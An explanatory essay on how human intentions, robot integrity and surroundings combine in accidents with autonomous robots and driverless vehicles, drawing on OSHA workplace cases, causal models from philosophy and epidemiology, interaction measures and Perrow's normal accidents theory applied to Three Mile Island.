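# How human intentions, system integrity and environment combine to cause accidents with autonomous robots

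## Hazards, accidents and the three factors behind them

An autonomous robot is a machine that moves and acts in the physical world without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless forklifts, self-driving cars and aircraft flying under automatic control. How such machines come to hurt people depends partly on the machine, partly on what people wanted it to do, and partly on the place where it was working. An accident in an American workplace in 2019 involved all three factors.

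### The accident of 24 May 2019

An employee was labeling pallets beside an automated guided vehicle (AGV), a driverless truck that carries loads around a plant or warehouse. The vehicle's software had previously excluded the area where she was working, but someone had changed the program to mark it as "free". The vehicle set down a full pallet of sorted tile there and pinned her between two pallets. A coworker tried the emergency stop at the back of the vehicle, but it failed. The employee went to hospital with a dislocated and fractured hip.

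This account comes from The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV*, an entry in a public register of incidents with commercial robots. Its only source is accident summary 116785.015 from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency for workplace safety. The entry does not give the location, the employer, who changed the software or why the emergency stop failed.

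Official records of robot accidents are hard to search by subject. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "Robot", which run to February 2024, have no entries between 3 April 2019 and 30 September 2019. Counts that depend on keywords can therefore miss accidents of this kind. *Robot-Related Fatalities at Work in the United States, 1992–2017* found 41 deaths through a keyword search of federal files. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022, 54 with stationary robots and 23 with mobile ones. The true totals are probably higher.

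### System, environment, hazard, failure, accident

To describe what went wrong in an accident, one must first distinguish the machine from its surroundings. *Securing the Interface* (Ladkin, 2009), a conference paper on safety between people and mobile robots, starts by defining an *agent* as anything that exhibits behaviour, meaning that some change in the world cannot be described without referring to it. A *system* is a collection of agents, human or artificial. Its *environment* consists of the objects outside the system that behave jointly with it. Ladkin separates independent artificial agents, such as a robotic vacuum cleaner, from components such as an autopilot, which works with pilots towards a purpose beyond its own task. Ladkin concedes that this distinction is fuzzy, because a robot servant also has to cooperate with the person holding a coffee cup. Cars, trains and aircraft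 can all be robots under these definitions.

The boundary between system and environment is a choice, and Ladkin (1998) suggests drawing it according to control. A runway's surface belongs to the system because an airport manager can clear snow from it, while a thunderstorm belongs to the environment because nobody can clear it away. In the tile accident, the vehicle, its software and its emergency stop were parts of the system. The employee with the labels did not operate the vehicle, so she was part of the environment, as were the pallets on the floor. An investigator interested in how the plant organised its work might draw the boundary more widely, since a manager can decide where people stand. The narrower boundary is more useful for comparing robots because it places people who do not operate the machine in the environment, where its designers have least control over events.

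A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm in unfavourable circumstances. The AGV was in such a state from the moment its software treated the labelling area as free, whether or not anyone was standing there.

The words "can lead" make this definition looser than an earlier one by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whom Ladkin quotes. Under Leveson's definition, a state is a hazard only if an accident is bound to follow once the surroundings are bad enough. An aircraft flying below 28,000 feet over the Himalayas meets that definition, because in some places and on some headings it cannot avoid a mountain. Ladkin tried Leveson's definition on a toy world of three objects. Each object has the value 1, 2 or 3 and can only step from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 3. One object steps at a time, and every possible step is equally likely. The first two objects are the system, and the third is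 the environment. The loss occurs when the three objects have the values 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

Suppose the three factors are at 1, 1, 3. The environment is already at its worst and cannot change again. The next step leads either to 2, 1, 3, from which the loss cannot occur, or to 1, 2, 3, which is the loss. The chance of an accident is one half, but Leveson's definition does not class the system's state as a hazard because the accident is not inevitable.

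A definition can also be too broad. *Definitions and Terminology*, a later chapter from Ladkin's group at the University of Bielefeld, considers defining a hazard as any system state that would cause an accident in some plausible state of the environment. Routine airline flights would then be hazards, because a violent enough storm would make an aircraft lose control. The chapter instead requires a hazard to raise risk substantially while leaving the accident less than certain. Hazards therefore come in degrees, and the term is informative only when a state makes harm clearly more likely. The chapter also allows for hazards in the environment, but reserving the term for system states makes it easier to distinguish the machine's contribution to an accident from that of its surroundings.

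A *failure* is the loss of a function that a part or system was meant to have. An *accident* is an event that causes unintended harm. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), treats accident as the narrower term because a failure need not harm anyone. This distinction is worth keeping, but the paper also classes every accident as a failure. That holds only under the very wide definition of failure it borrows from the US Department of Defense, which includes human error, enemy jamming and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

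Accidents can happen without a failure in the ordinary, narrower sense of the word. *What is System Safety?*, another of the Bielefeld chapters, gives the example of a car that has not failed but, while travelling at normal speed, collides with something that moves into its path. The chapter also distinguishes failures from hazards. A car going too fast for the conditions is a hazard without a failure, while a fuel-injection problem that slightly reduces engine power is a failure but generally not a hazard. In the tile accident, the vehicle's program allowed it to set down the pallet, so by these definitions the only known failure was that of the emergency stop.

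### Intention, integrity and environment

*Intention* is what a designer, operator or bystander wants to happen and expects the robot to do. We need to consider each person's intentions separately because they can be reasonable on their own and still clash with someone else's. Whoever marked the labelling area as free presumably wanted the vehicle to use the space. The employee presumably expected it to stay out, as it had before. The designers had fitted an emergency stop, so they must have expected people nearby to be able to stop the vehicle by hand.

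Ladkin recounts a similar second-hand story from a robotics laboratory. During a technical meeting, an android in the corner began to move rapidly. A researcher elsewhere was loading new software into it and didn't realise that the robot was executing the software directly. She wanted to install a program, while the people in the room expected the robot to stay still. Ladkin mentions no injury. To prevent such events, Ladkin proposes an interlock, a device that blocks an action until some condition holds. The robot would start only if a person explicitly intended it to, and that person would also be responsible for clearing the area.

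*System integrity* is the degree to which hardware, software and configuration do what their specification requires. Engineers use the term in several incompatible ways, which *Integrity*, also from Bielefeld, compares. In the industrial security standard IEC 62443, integrity is a quality of a system. In the functional safety standard IEC 61508, safety integrity is the probability that a safety-related system will perform its safety functions satisfactorily over a stated period. A working group of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP) defines integrity as the absence of improper alterations.

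The chapter raises an objection to the IFIP version. In February 2014 an Apple operating-system update contained a bug, known as "goto fail", that stopped an essential function from working. Apple had authorised the update, so the alteration was proper despite the failure. The chapter therefore proposes functional integrity, which a system keeps as long as the behaviour that serves its requirements stays the same.

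The disagreement affects whether the vehicle in the tile accident had integrity. Under the IFIP definition, the vehicle kept its integrity if an authorised person marked the area as free, because the alteration was then proper. If the vehicle is judged by a specification that kept it out of the labelling area, it had lost integrity before it moved. If it is judged by the new program, its driving and placing functions were intact and only the emergency stop fell short. We therefore need to know which specification applies before we can say whether a robot had integrity.

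Even a robot with full integrity can be dangerous. eLCOSH's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* describes the death of a 45-year-old dock coordinator in December 2015 at a water-bottling company in Washington State that moved its pallets with driverless forklifts. When a sensor detected an obstacle, the forklift stopped and sounded an alarm until a worker removed the object. According to the manufacturer's manual, workers were supposed to press the emergency stop before removing it. If they did not, the forklift resumed its task as soon as the obstacle was gone.

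Strips of plastic wrap often tore off the pallets, stuck to the forks and set off the alarm. Investigators believe the coordinator reached under the raised forks to pull out a strip without pressing the emergency stop, and that he was outside the sensor's field. With the plastic gone, the forks came down and crushed him against the wheel cover. These findings are preliminary, but if they are right, the sensor, the alarm and the automatic restart all worked as designed.

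A robot that has completely stopped working can be harmless or hazardous, depending on its environment. A robotic vacuum cleaner with a burnt-out motor sits on the carpet and hurts nobody. A self-driving car that loses its motor is just as broken, but it is a hazard if it stops in the fast lane of a motorway.

The remaining factor, the *environment*, is everything outside the system that affects it or that it affects, including people who do not operate it. In the bottling plant, it included the plastic strips, which often gave people a reason to reach under the forks.

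### Autonomy and open settings

Autonomy is a matter of degree. UNIDIR, writing for the debate on autonomous weapons, describes a spectrum from remotely controlled machines through automatic and automated ones to fully autonomous ones. An automated system follows prescriptive rules without deviation, while an autonomous system assesses its surroundings to select its actions, usually in pursuit of goals that people have set beforehand. The tile AGV seems closer to automated than fully autonomous because, although it travelled without a driver, its program fixed where it was allowed to put down a load.

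Research fields also differ over what autonomy means, as Ertle (2013) notes in *Safety of Autonomous Cognitive-oriented Robots*, a dissertation on service robots. For safety, it is more useful to ask which steps a machine takes without a human command. The forklift in the bottling plant was fairly simple by current standards, but it killed the coordinator when it restarted on its own.

The same degree of autonomy can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. Traditional factory robots stand on a fixed base inside a fenced cell. Ladkin describes the usual protection as a motion interlock, which allows a person within the robot's reach only while the robot is disabled. This arrangement simplifies the environment so much that an engineer can more or less list what is in it. It also removes bystanders, whose intentions could clash with the operator's.

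Guarding a robot cell does not always keep people out. SafetyNow's *Warehouse Automation Robots AGVs and Worker Interaction Safety Fatality File* reprints an OSHA account of a cell with solid walls on three sides, a chain-link fence on the fourth and interlocked gates. On 30 March 2004 an employee entered while the robot was running, and the robot killed the employee against a testing machine. The gates were found closed afterwards. The employee may have climbed the fence or crawled through the conveyor opening.

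An *open setting* is a place whose contents, people and events the designers can neither list in full nor control. Public streets and private homes are examples. The floor where the tile AGV worked falls between a street and a cell, because the employer could decide who came in but people and vehicles shared the space.

The choice of method for finding hazards depends heavily on whether the robot works in a closed or an open environment. According to *Identifying hazards*, the University of York's guidance page on robotic and autonomous systems, checklists and structured brainstorms are adequate in many cases, particularly when the robot takes over a well-understood human task in a closed environment. The page says more guidance is needed for open environments and novel behaviour. Woodman (2011) argues that the manufacturing industry's design methods are not appropriate for robots in unstructured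 environments, because a system that must adapt to changing surroundings is too complex for them.

Ertle identifies a type of hazard, mostly prevented by fences, in which objects that a robot handles interact with other objects nearby. For example, a robot might put something hot down on something flammable. According to Ertle, neither research nor the relevant safety standards addressed such hazards in 2013. The tile accident nearly fits this pattern, because the vehicle's load and another pallet injured the employee, who was between them.

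### The claim about combinations

The thesis is that many serious accidents with autonomous robots result from an unforeseen combination of human intentions, the robot's behavior and its surroundings, rather than from a single fault.

The tile accident is a less clear example than it looks. The vehicle would not have pinned the employee if the area had remained excluded or if she had been labelling pallets elsewhere. The role of the emergency stop is less certain. The coworker may have reached it only after the pallet had broken the employee's hip, so a working stop might have changed little. One could also argue that a single mistake, opening an area to a driverless vehicle without checking who worked there, explains the injury well enough.

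Every robot has makers, parts and surroundings, so an investigator can find something to write under all three headings after almost any accident. Filling in the headings is therefore weak evidence for the thesis. Supporting it requires cases in which the factors together caused harm that their separate effects do not explain, and in which the people involved could not easily have foreseen the combination. Showing that the separate effects do not explain the harm requires its own test.

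## How separate causes combine into one accident

A driverless truck might store pallets in a warehouse. Its map should mark one zone as closed because people sometimes work there. The truck can crush someone in that zone if three conditions hold at once: a person is in the zone, the map wrongly shows it as open, and the emergency stop fails. If any of the three is missing, nobody gets hurt. After an accident, most people would want to call each condition a cause, although none was enough to cause the harm alone.

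### Causes as parts of a sufficient set

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, explained this use of the word "cause" with a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. According to Mackie, the experts mean that the short circuit belonged to a set of conditions that together were enough for the fire, and that the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. They know that the short circuit was not sufficient by itself, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and the absence of a well-placed sprinkler. They also know that it was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could have set the house on fire instead. Mackie called such a cause an *INUS condition*, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a set that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

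In symbols, A is an INUS condition of a result P if, for some X and Y, P happens exactly when "(A and X) or Y" is true, and neither A nor X is enough by itself. In the warehouse, A could be the wrong map. X is then everything else the accident needed, including the person, the failed stop and a pallet bound for that zone. Y is every other way of getting crushed there, such as a mistake by a forklift driver. Investigators can rarely list X and Y in full, but they can still know that the map was a cause.

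What counts as the cause also depends on which cases we compare. Mackie calls the range of cases being compared the *causal field*. Exposure to radiation may explain why a man has skin cancer now when he did not have it before, but it cannot explain why he has it when other men with the same exposure do not. Likewise, a warehouse manager and a manufacturer can both be right when they blame different causes for the same accident. The manager, who compares today with yesterday, may blame the map, while the manufacturer, which compares this warehouse with others using the same bad map, may blame the presence of people in the zone.

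Epidemiologists use a similar model, which Kenneth Rothman introduced in 1976. *Educational note*, a guide to types of causes, quotes his definition of a cause as something that "initiates or permits" a sequence of events resulting in an effect. "Permits" is important for robots because it covers failures such as that of an emergency stop, which doesn't start the sequence but lets the truck keep moving.

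*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) draws each complete causal mechanism as a pie. The slices are *component causes*, and the whole pie is a *sufficient cause*, a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces disease. In one example, a person breaks a hip on an icy path. The causes include the ice, the person's shoes, the lack of a handrail and a head injury that damaged the person's balance many years earlier. Causes that act at different times can therefore combine to produce one accident, and the warehouse map may have been wrong for months before anyone stepped into the zone.

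The strength of a cause depends on how common the other causes needed for the accident are. Suppose a truck with a wrong map has an accident only when someone is in the zone and the stop fails. If people are in the zone in 1% of hours and the stop independently fails in 1%, both conditions are met in one hour in 10,000. If people are there half the time, both are met in one hour in 200, even though the map and the truck are the same.

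Shares of causation can also add up to more than 100%. Rothman and Greenland give invented rates of head and neck cancer: 12 cases per 100,000 person-years among people who smoke and drink, 3 among those who only drink and 4 among those who only smoke. Among people who do both, smoking then accounts for 9 of every 12 cases, or 75%, and drinking for 8, or 67%. The shares overlap because some cases required both smoking and drinking. For the same reason, even if human error causes 90% of robot accidents, technical faults could still cause more than 10%.

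### The removal test

*Unraveling Causality*, a review of epidemiological methods, associates the sufficient-cause model with the question "why does it happen?" and the counterfactual model with "what if?". In Why-Because Analysis, the accident investigation method that Ladkin's group developed, investigators answer the first question by asking the second one many times.

*An Example of Why-Because Analysis*, a chapter from the group, sets out the steps. The investigator lists the facts that might matter, decides which event was the accident, and works backwards from it, drawing arrows from causes to effects. Each arrow from A to B has to pass the *Counterfactual Test*. Suppose that A had not occurred but everything else had stayed the same. A is a necessary causal factor in B only if B could not then have occurred. An accident narrative typically contains between 20 and 150 relevant facts,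 and the investigator usually runs two to ten times as many tests as there are facts on the list.

In *Why-Because Analysis*, Sanders adds a check for missing causes, the *Causal Sufficiency Test*. The investigator asks whether the effect had to happen once all its listed causes were present. If it did not, the list is incomplete. In Sanders's example, the causes of a collision between two trains include a signal failure, a phone failure, and a signaller and a driver who both believed the line ahead was clear.

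The Bielefeld chapter applies the Counterfactual Test to a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm on 14 September 1993. The aircraft braked too late, ran off the end of the runway, hit an earth bank and burned. A pilot and a passenger died. The test is easy to apply to the pilot's death. If the aircraft had not hit the bank, he would almost certainly not have struck the inside of the cockpit so hard, and without that blow he could presumably have got out as his colleague did.

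The passenger's death is harder to analyse. He died of carbon monoxide poisoning while unconscious in his seat. For him to have breathed clean air, the fire would have to have been much smaller, which suggests a gentler impact, a slower approach and perhaps no accident at all. Because so much besides the carbon monoxide would have changed, the chapter treats the result of the test as indeterminate and relies on the pathologist's finding instead.

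The impact and the fire were each enough to damage the aircraft, a situation philosophers call *overdetermination*. The aircraft would still have been damaged without the fire, so the test, taken literally, wrongly implies that the fire was not a cause. The chapter advises investigators to recognise such cases and establish the causes in some other way.

The same problem can arise with robots. Suppose that the warehouse truck had both a wrong map and a faulty position sensor, and that either fault alone would have sent it into the closed zone. The accident would still have happened if someone had fixed only one of them. An investigator who asks of each fault whether the accident would have happened without it will therefore conclude that neither was a cause.

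Mackie discusses a barn full of straw that lightning and a tramp's cigarette set alight at the same place and time. He thinks we would ordinarily hesitate to say that either one caused the fire, and that we are free to decide how to use the word "cause" in such cases. For safety purposes, it is better to count both as causes, because both need fixing. Andreas and Günther (2022) describe how later theories reach that result. Under these theories, something is a cause if the effect would depend on it in the absence of the other cause. If a faulty sensor and a wrong map were each enough to cause a robot accident, both would count, because the accident would depend on the map if the sensor were sound and on the sensor if the map were right.

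Sometimes looking further back is enough to find a cause that passes the Counterfactual Test. At Warsaw, the fire does not pass, but the collision with the earth bank does, because it led to both the fire and the impact damage.

*Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) shows how often a person can have two complete sets of causes at once. In one example, an exposure causes a disease together with component A, and components B and C cause the same disease without the exposure. If A, B and C each have a prevalence of 40%, 6.4% of exposed people have both sets. If the sets share A, so that the second is A and B, the figure rises to 16%. In the warehouse, every set of causes that ends in a crushing includes a person in the zone, so redundant causes may be fairly common there, and the removal test may often miss them.

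One cause can also act before another does. If the wrong map leads to a crushing accident at noon and the faulty sensor would have led to one at three o'clock, the map was still necessary for the accident at noon. Investigators should therefore ask whether this accident would have happened when it did without a given cause, rather than whether any accident would have happened that day.

Under a strict reading of "or could have", a safeguard's failure may not count as a necessary causal factor even if it made the accident much more likely. Suppose that a working emergency stop would prevent nine crushings out of ten. The accident could still have happened if the stop had worked, so the stop's failure does not count, although it made the accident ten times as likely. Comparing probabilities is more informative for safeguards like this.

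### Measuring interaction

Let p₁₁ be the probability of an accident when two conditions are both present, p₁₀ and p₀₁ the probabilities when only one or only the other is present, and p₀₀ the probability when neither is. The separate effects are p₁₀ − p₀₀ and p₀₁ − p₀₀, and the joint effect is p₁₁ − p₀₀. *Interaction* is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, which simplifies to:

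I = p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀

If I is zero, the effects simply add up. If it is positive, the combination is worse than the sum of its parts.

*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) illustrates the formula with data on lung cancer. The risk was 0.11% for non-smokers not exposed to asbestos, 0.67% for non-smokers exposed to it, 0.95% for smokers not exposed to it and 4.5% for smokers exposed to it. The interaction is 0.0450 − 0.0095 − 0.0067 + 0.0011 = 0.0299, so about three percentage points of the 4.5% risk came from the combination of smoking and asbestos exposure.

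In the warehouse example, the two conditions are a wrong map and a person in the zone. We assume that the stop fails in 1% of hours and that harm follows whenever it fails while both conditions hold. No one is harmed if the zone is empty or the map is right, so only p₁₁ is above zero, at 0.01. I is therefore also 0.01, and interaction accounts for all of the risk.

The measured interaction between two causes depends on whether one adds or multiplies their effects. In the cancer data, smoking alone multiplied the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1. Multiplying these gives about 53, but the risk for people with both was only 41 times the baseline, so the interaction is negative on the multiplicative scale. If both causes have some effect, they must interact on at least one of the two scales. VanderWeele and Knol therefore consider it fairly uninteresting to say only that an interaction exists.

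Differences in risk are more useful for safety than ratios because they show how many people a measure would protect. Asbestos added 3.55 percentage points to the risk for smokers and 0.56 for non-smokers, so removing it from smokers' homes first would save more lives. Comparing the ratios would misleadingly favor starting with non-smokers' homes.

### Chains, coincidences and common causes

Conditions can come to be present together in several ways, and how this happens is separate from how they interact once they are.

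In a *chain*, each event causes the next. For example, a worn wheel makes a delivery robot misjudge its position, so it leaves the pavement and hits a cyclist. In a *coincidence*, the conditions are unrelated. A hospital robot's bumper sensor might fail on the same afternoon that a visitor leaves a pushchair in the corridor. A *common cause* makes several conditions likely at once. A power cut might make the hospital robot restart with an old map and also send staff into a corridor that is usually empty.

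Ladkin mentions a possible fault in which a robot servant might pour coffee on someone's head because somebody had loaded two incompatible versions of its control modules. This illustrates interaction, since each version could be harmless when paired with a compatible one. An accident can involve both interaction and a common cause. The power cut explains why the old map and the staff were present at the same time, and interaction describes how much the two raised the risk in combination.

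Engineers make a similar distinction when they analyse failures. Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* reproduces the definitions in the functional safety standard for road vehicles. A common cause failure occurs when a single event or root cause makes two or more elements fail, and a cascading failure occurs when one element's failure causes another's. Both are dependent failures, and exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms* quotes a definition stating that the probability of such failures occurring together is not the "simple product" of their separate probabilities. However, a person who steps into a zone is not a failed element, so an analysis of dependent failures alone could overlook the danger in the warehouse.

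The philosopher Hans Reichenbach argued that an improbable coincidence points to a common cause. In one of his examples, which Hofer-Szabó quotes in *The Common Cause Principle*, both lamps in a room suddenly go out, and we look for a burned-out fuse because two bulbs are unlikely to fail together by chance. In another, two actors usually eat at the same restaurants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) supposes that the food is tainted 10% of the time, and that each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill when it is and a 10% chance when it is not. Each actor's overall chance of falling ill is then 17%. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill 2.89% of the time, but the shared food raises the figure to 7.3%.

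Even when both actors are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is only about 88%. Investigators who find several dangerous conditions together should therefore look for a common cause, but they cannot assume there was one.

### A common cause in the warehouse

Suppose a person is in the warehouse zone in 1% of hours, the map is wrong in 0.1% and the stop fails in 1%. If these conditions are independent, all three coincide in one hour in 10 million (0.01 × 0.001 × 0.01).

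Now suppose that there is too much stock for the shelves in 1% of hours. Staff enter the zone to move the stock, and someone opens the zone on the map to make more room. During this overflow, a person is in the zone in half of the hours and the map is wrong in a tenth of them. The overall rates stay the same, so the map's errors, which occur in 0.1% of all hours, all happen during the overflow. The stop is as likely to fail during the overflow as at any other time.

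| Condition | Normal hours (99% of the total) | Overflow hours (1%) | All hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the zone | about 0.5% | 50% | 1% |
| Map wrong | 0% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Stop fails | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| All three together | never | 1 hour in 2,000 | 1 hour in 200,000 |

The three conditions now coincide 50 times as often. A fleet that runs for 50 million robot-hours a year would have 250 coincidences instead of 5. An engineer who measured each condition's overall rate perfectly and multiplied the rates would still expect 5, because none of those rates has changed. IADC Lexicon's *Dependent Failures*, quoting an oil-industry standard, likewise warns that safety studies underestimate the result if they ignore dependencies.

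The figure of 250 holds only if, during the overflow, the map is as likely to be wrong when someone is in the zone as when it is empty. If someone were there whenever the map was wrong, there would be 500 coincidences a year. If staff always cleared the zone before opening it on the map and kept people out until it was closed again, there would be none. The procedure for changing the map could therefore matter more than the reliability of the emergency stop.

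The overflow could also affect the stop. If boxes blocked the button and made the stop fail in half of the overflow hours, while its overall failure rate stayed at 1%, there would be 12,500 coincidences a year. Not all of them would injure someone, because the truck may have no pallet to deliver to the zone in that hour.

### The objection that every accident has many causes

One could object that the thesis about combinations is trivial because every accident has many causes. Rothman and Greenland's work supports this objection. They argue that every case of disease has both genetic and environmental causes. They say the same of deaths by lightning, since inherited athletic ability may affect how often someone is outdoors in a storm. Likewise, human intentions, system integrity and environment all contribute to every robot accident.

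The objection holds against the claim that accidents have several causes. A stronger claim is that each condition was acceptable alone and only the combination was dangerous. Many accidents don't fit this description. For example, a truck with no working brakes is dangerous on almost any floor where people walk, even though an accident also requires somebody to be in its way. The stronger claim is also narrower than the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of why some kinds of system are prone to accidents, because it concerns a particular accident.

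To make the claim precise, we need a limit on acceptable risk. The risk must stay below the limit under each condition alone and exceed it when the conditions combine. The combined risk must also be greater than the sum of the separate risks. Suppose the limit is 10 injuries per million hours, and a wet floor alone causes 6 and heavy loads alone cause 6. If together they cause 12, the combination exceeds the limit, but anyone who knew the separate risks could have predicted that by adding them.

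A wrong map is acceptable alone only if the risk stays below the limit when people enter the zone as often as they normally do. The map is harmless while the zone is empty, but a manager who tolerates it cannot assume that the zone will stay empty. The 2019 warehouse accident does not meet this condition if employees regularly worked in the area that someone opened to the vehicle.

Evidence from other sites could refute the claim that separate causes combined in a given accident. If wrong maps had led to injuries at a similar rate in warehouses with working emergency stops, the failed stop would have added little. Accident reports alone cannot settle this because they leave out the hours in which the map was wrong and nobody was hurt. Investigators would need records of those hours or a simulation of the accident. Three conditions, each present or absent, give eight combinations to simulate.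 If the truck crushes someone in a run with only one condition present, the claim is false. It is also false if removing one condition makes no difference, provided the investigators have checked for redundant causes.

Investigators with data from a large fleet can apply a test that VanderWeele and Knol describe. If p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ is greater than zero, there must be some cases in which the outcome occurs with both conditions but would not occur with only one. For the cancer data, the result is 0.0288. The test assumes that nothing else distorts the comparison, which may be untrue in a warehouse, where a busy shift could bring people into the zone and also make them tired and careless. Such cases may also exist when the result is zero or below.

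The thesis also includes the claim that the combination was unforeseen, which written records can disprove. If the manufacturer's manual or the employer's risk assessment had already warned about people entering the zone while the map showed it as open, someone had foreseen the danger, even though the accident may still have needed all of its conditions.

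## Theories of why complex systems have accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems nobody can foresee every dangerous combination of failures, however careful they are. He developed this theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania and published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) describes a normal accident as one in which "everyone tries very hard to play safe", but two or more failures interact unexpectedly and set off a cascade. Perrow calls these accidents normal, though they may be rare, because they follow from the structure of the system.

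The argument has three premises:

1. In an *interactively complex* system, parts affect each other in unplanned and hidden ways, so operators cannot see what is going wrong.
2. In a *tightly coupled* system, there is so little slack that a disturbance spreads before anyone can step in.
3. Complexity calls for local control and tight coupling calls for central control, so no organisation can manage both well.

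Perrow concludes that a system whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled will eventually have an accident. If that accident could be catastrophic, he thinks we should redesign the system or give it up.

### Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island reactor heated water in a sealed, high-pressure loop called the primary system. This water passed its heat to a secondary loop, where steam drove a turbine. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding the secondary loop stopped. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* attributes this to a mechanical or electrical failure. Ohio University's *Book Review*, a course summary of Perrow's book, attributes it to a probable false signal caused by a leak of perhaps a cup of water.

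The accident then developed as follows:

1. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically, but the fuel kept producing heat from radioactive decay.
2. Emergency pumps started, but two valves that workers had closed for maintenance two days earlier blocked the water. A repair tag hid one of the two warning lights, and the operators took eight minutes to find the problem.
3. Pressure rose in the primary system, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed again 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the power holding it open had gone off, so the operators thought it had shut.
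4. Cooling water escaped through the valve. No instrument measured the water level around the core, so the operators relied on the level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates pressure. That level was rising. They cut back the emergency cooling water because a completely full pressuriser could no longer absorb shocks that might break the pipes.
5. The low pressure made the main coolant pumps vibrate, and the operators turned them off. The core overheated and partly melted.

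The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*. The plant lost about 32,000 gallons of coolant in the first 100 minutes, more than a third of the system's capacity. According to the same account, the accident would have stayed minor if the valve had closed, if the operators had noticed it was open and shut a backup valve, or if they had left the emergency water on. Each of these causes therefore passes the Counterfactual Test. The NRC found no detectable health effects from the small radioactive releases.

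### Interactions that operators cannot see

Three Mile Island supports the first premise well. The pressuriser was about to fill, so the operators sensibly cut the emergency water. This was a terrible response to a leak, but they could not tell that they had one. *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981) describes how they discounted a sudden pressure spike as an instrument fault, which was reasonable because other instruments were faulty. So many alarms were sounding that they had to turn some off.

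Even with hindsight, it was unclear what operators should do. After the accident, the reactor's manufacturer told plants to keep the emergency water running. A few months later, operators at another plant followed the new instructions and found them dangerous, and the advice moved back towards the old version.

However, interactive complexity is hard to measure. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that Perrow offers a long list of complex features instead of a definition. He also rates whole industries, although designs within an industry differ. For example, he classifies space missions as complex and tightly coupled, but spacecraft designers use conservative, loosely coupled designs. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred some ratings from how often each kind of system had accidents, which would make the argument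 circular.

Perrow replied that researchers should test his scheme on new systems, using stricter definitions. Leveson and colleagues would go further and rate individual designs. Before a robot has had any accidents, an engineer could count how many of its functions depend on the same position estimate, battery or radio link. The objection therefore weakens Perrow's ranking of industries more than his premise. His critics agree that engineers cannot fully analyse or test very complex systems.

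### Too little time to correct them

The second premise concerns time. Perrow writes that the steam generators in the type of reactor at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in other firms' designs. The slower designs give operators more time to realise that their first explanation is wrong.

Complexity and coupling cannot cause an accident without some event to set it off. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, by Ladkin's RVS group at Bielefeld, points out that both are states, whereas an accident is an event. This makes Perrow's theory hard to refute, because a defender can always say of a system that has had no accident that the triggering event has not happened yet. The political scientist Scott Sagan collected many near misses with nuclear weapons, and Leveson and colleagues note that these can be read as proof of either luck or good defences.

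Perrow's definition of a normal accident also makes his theory hard to disprove. He distinguishes normal accidents from ordinary component failures by whether anyone could have anticipated the sequence of events. If a critic finds a memo that predicted an accident, a defender can reply that the accident was not a normal one.

Accident rates look like a better test of Perrow's theory, and they seem to count against it. He rates nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, but no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident when Leveson and colleagues wrote, and airliners rarely crash. Mining, which he rates much lower, has historically been very dangerous. A defender can reply that mines kill people through well-understood hazards, while the theory concerns only accidents from hidden interactions.

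That reply is fair, but it means a proper test must compare systems with the same hazard and different amounts of slack. A company could run two fleets of identical robots on similar streets, with one fleet at half speed to give it more slack. If accidents from unexpected interactions were just as common in the slower fleet, that would be strong evidence against the premise about coupling.

### Local or central control

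Operators of a complex system need freedom to act on their own because nobody can write a procedure for an interaction that nobody has predicted. In a tightly coupled system, one operator's improvisation immediately affects everyone else, so someone has to coordinate them. Perrow thinks an organisation that is good at giving operators freedom will be bad at coordinating them, and vice versa.

Researchers on *high-reliability organisations*, led by Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, disagreed. They studied organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids. Later work in this tradition identified five habits these organisations share: staff look constantly for signs of failure, distrust simple explanations, watch operations closely, practise recovering from surprises, and let the person with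 the relevant expertise decide. A carrier has a strict chain of command, but even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing, so central and local control can apparently coexist.

Leveson and colleagues reply that a sailor's power to abort a landing on an aircraft carrier is a special case. The sailor can only move the situation towards a safe state, and there is usually little other traffic near a carrier. At a busy airport, a pilot who aborts a landing may come too close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. An emergency stop on a robot is like the sailor's power. Anyone can safely be allowed to use it where standing still is safe, as in most warehouses, but not where the robot could stop on a railway crossing.

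Leveson and colleagues also doubt that these organisations were tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into sectors, and an aircraft carrier in peacetime can postpone flights in bad weather. Both used technology that had changed slowly over decades, whereas a robot company may change its software every few weeks. Finally, researchers who study only organisations with good safety records cannot tell whether the five habits produced those records, because organisations with bad records may have the same habits.

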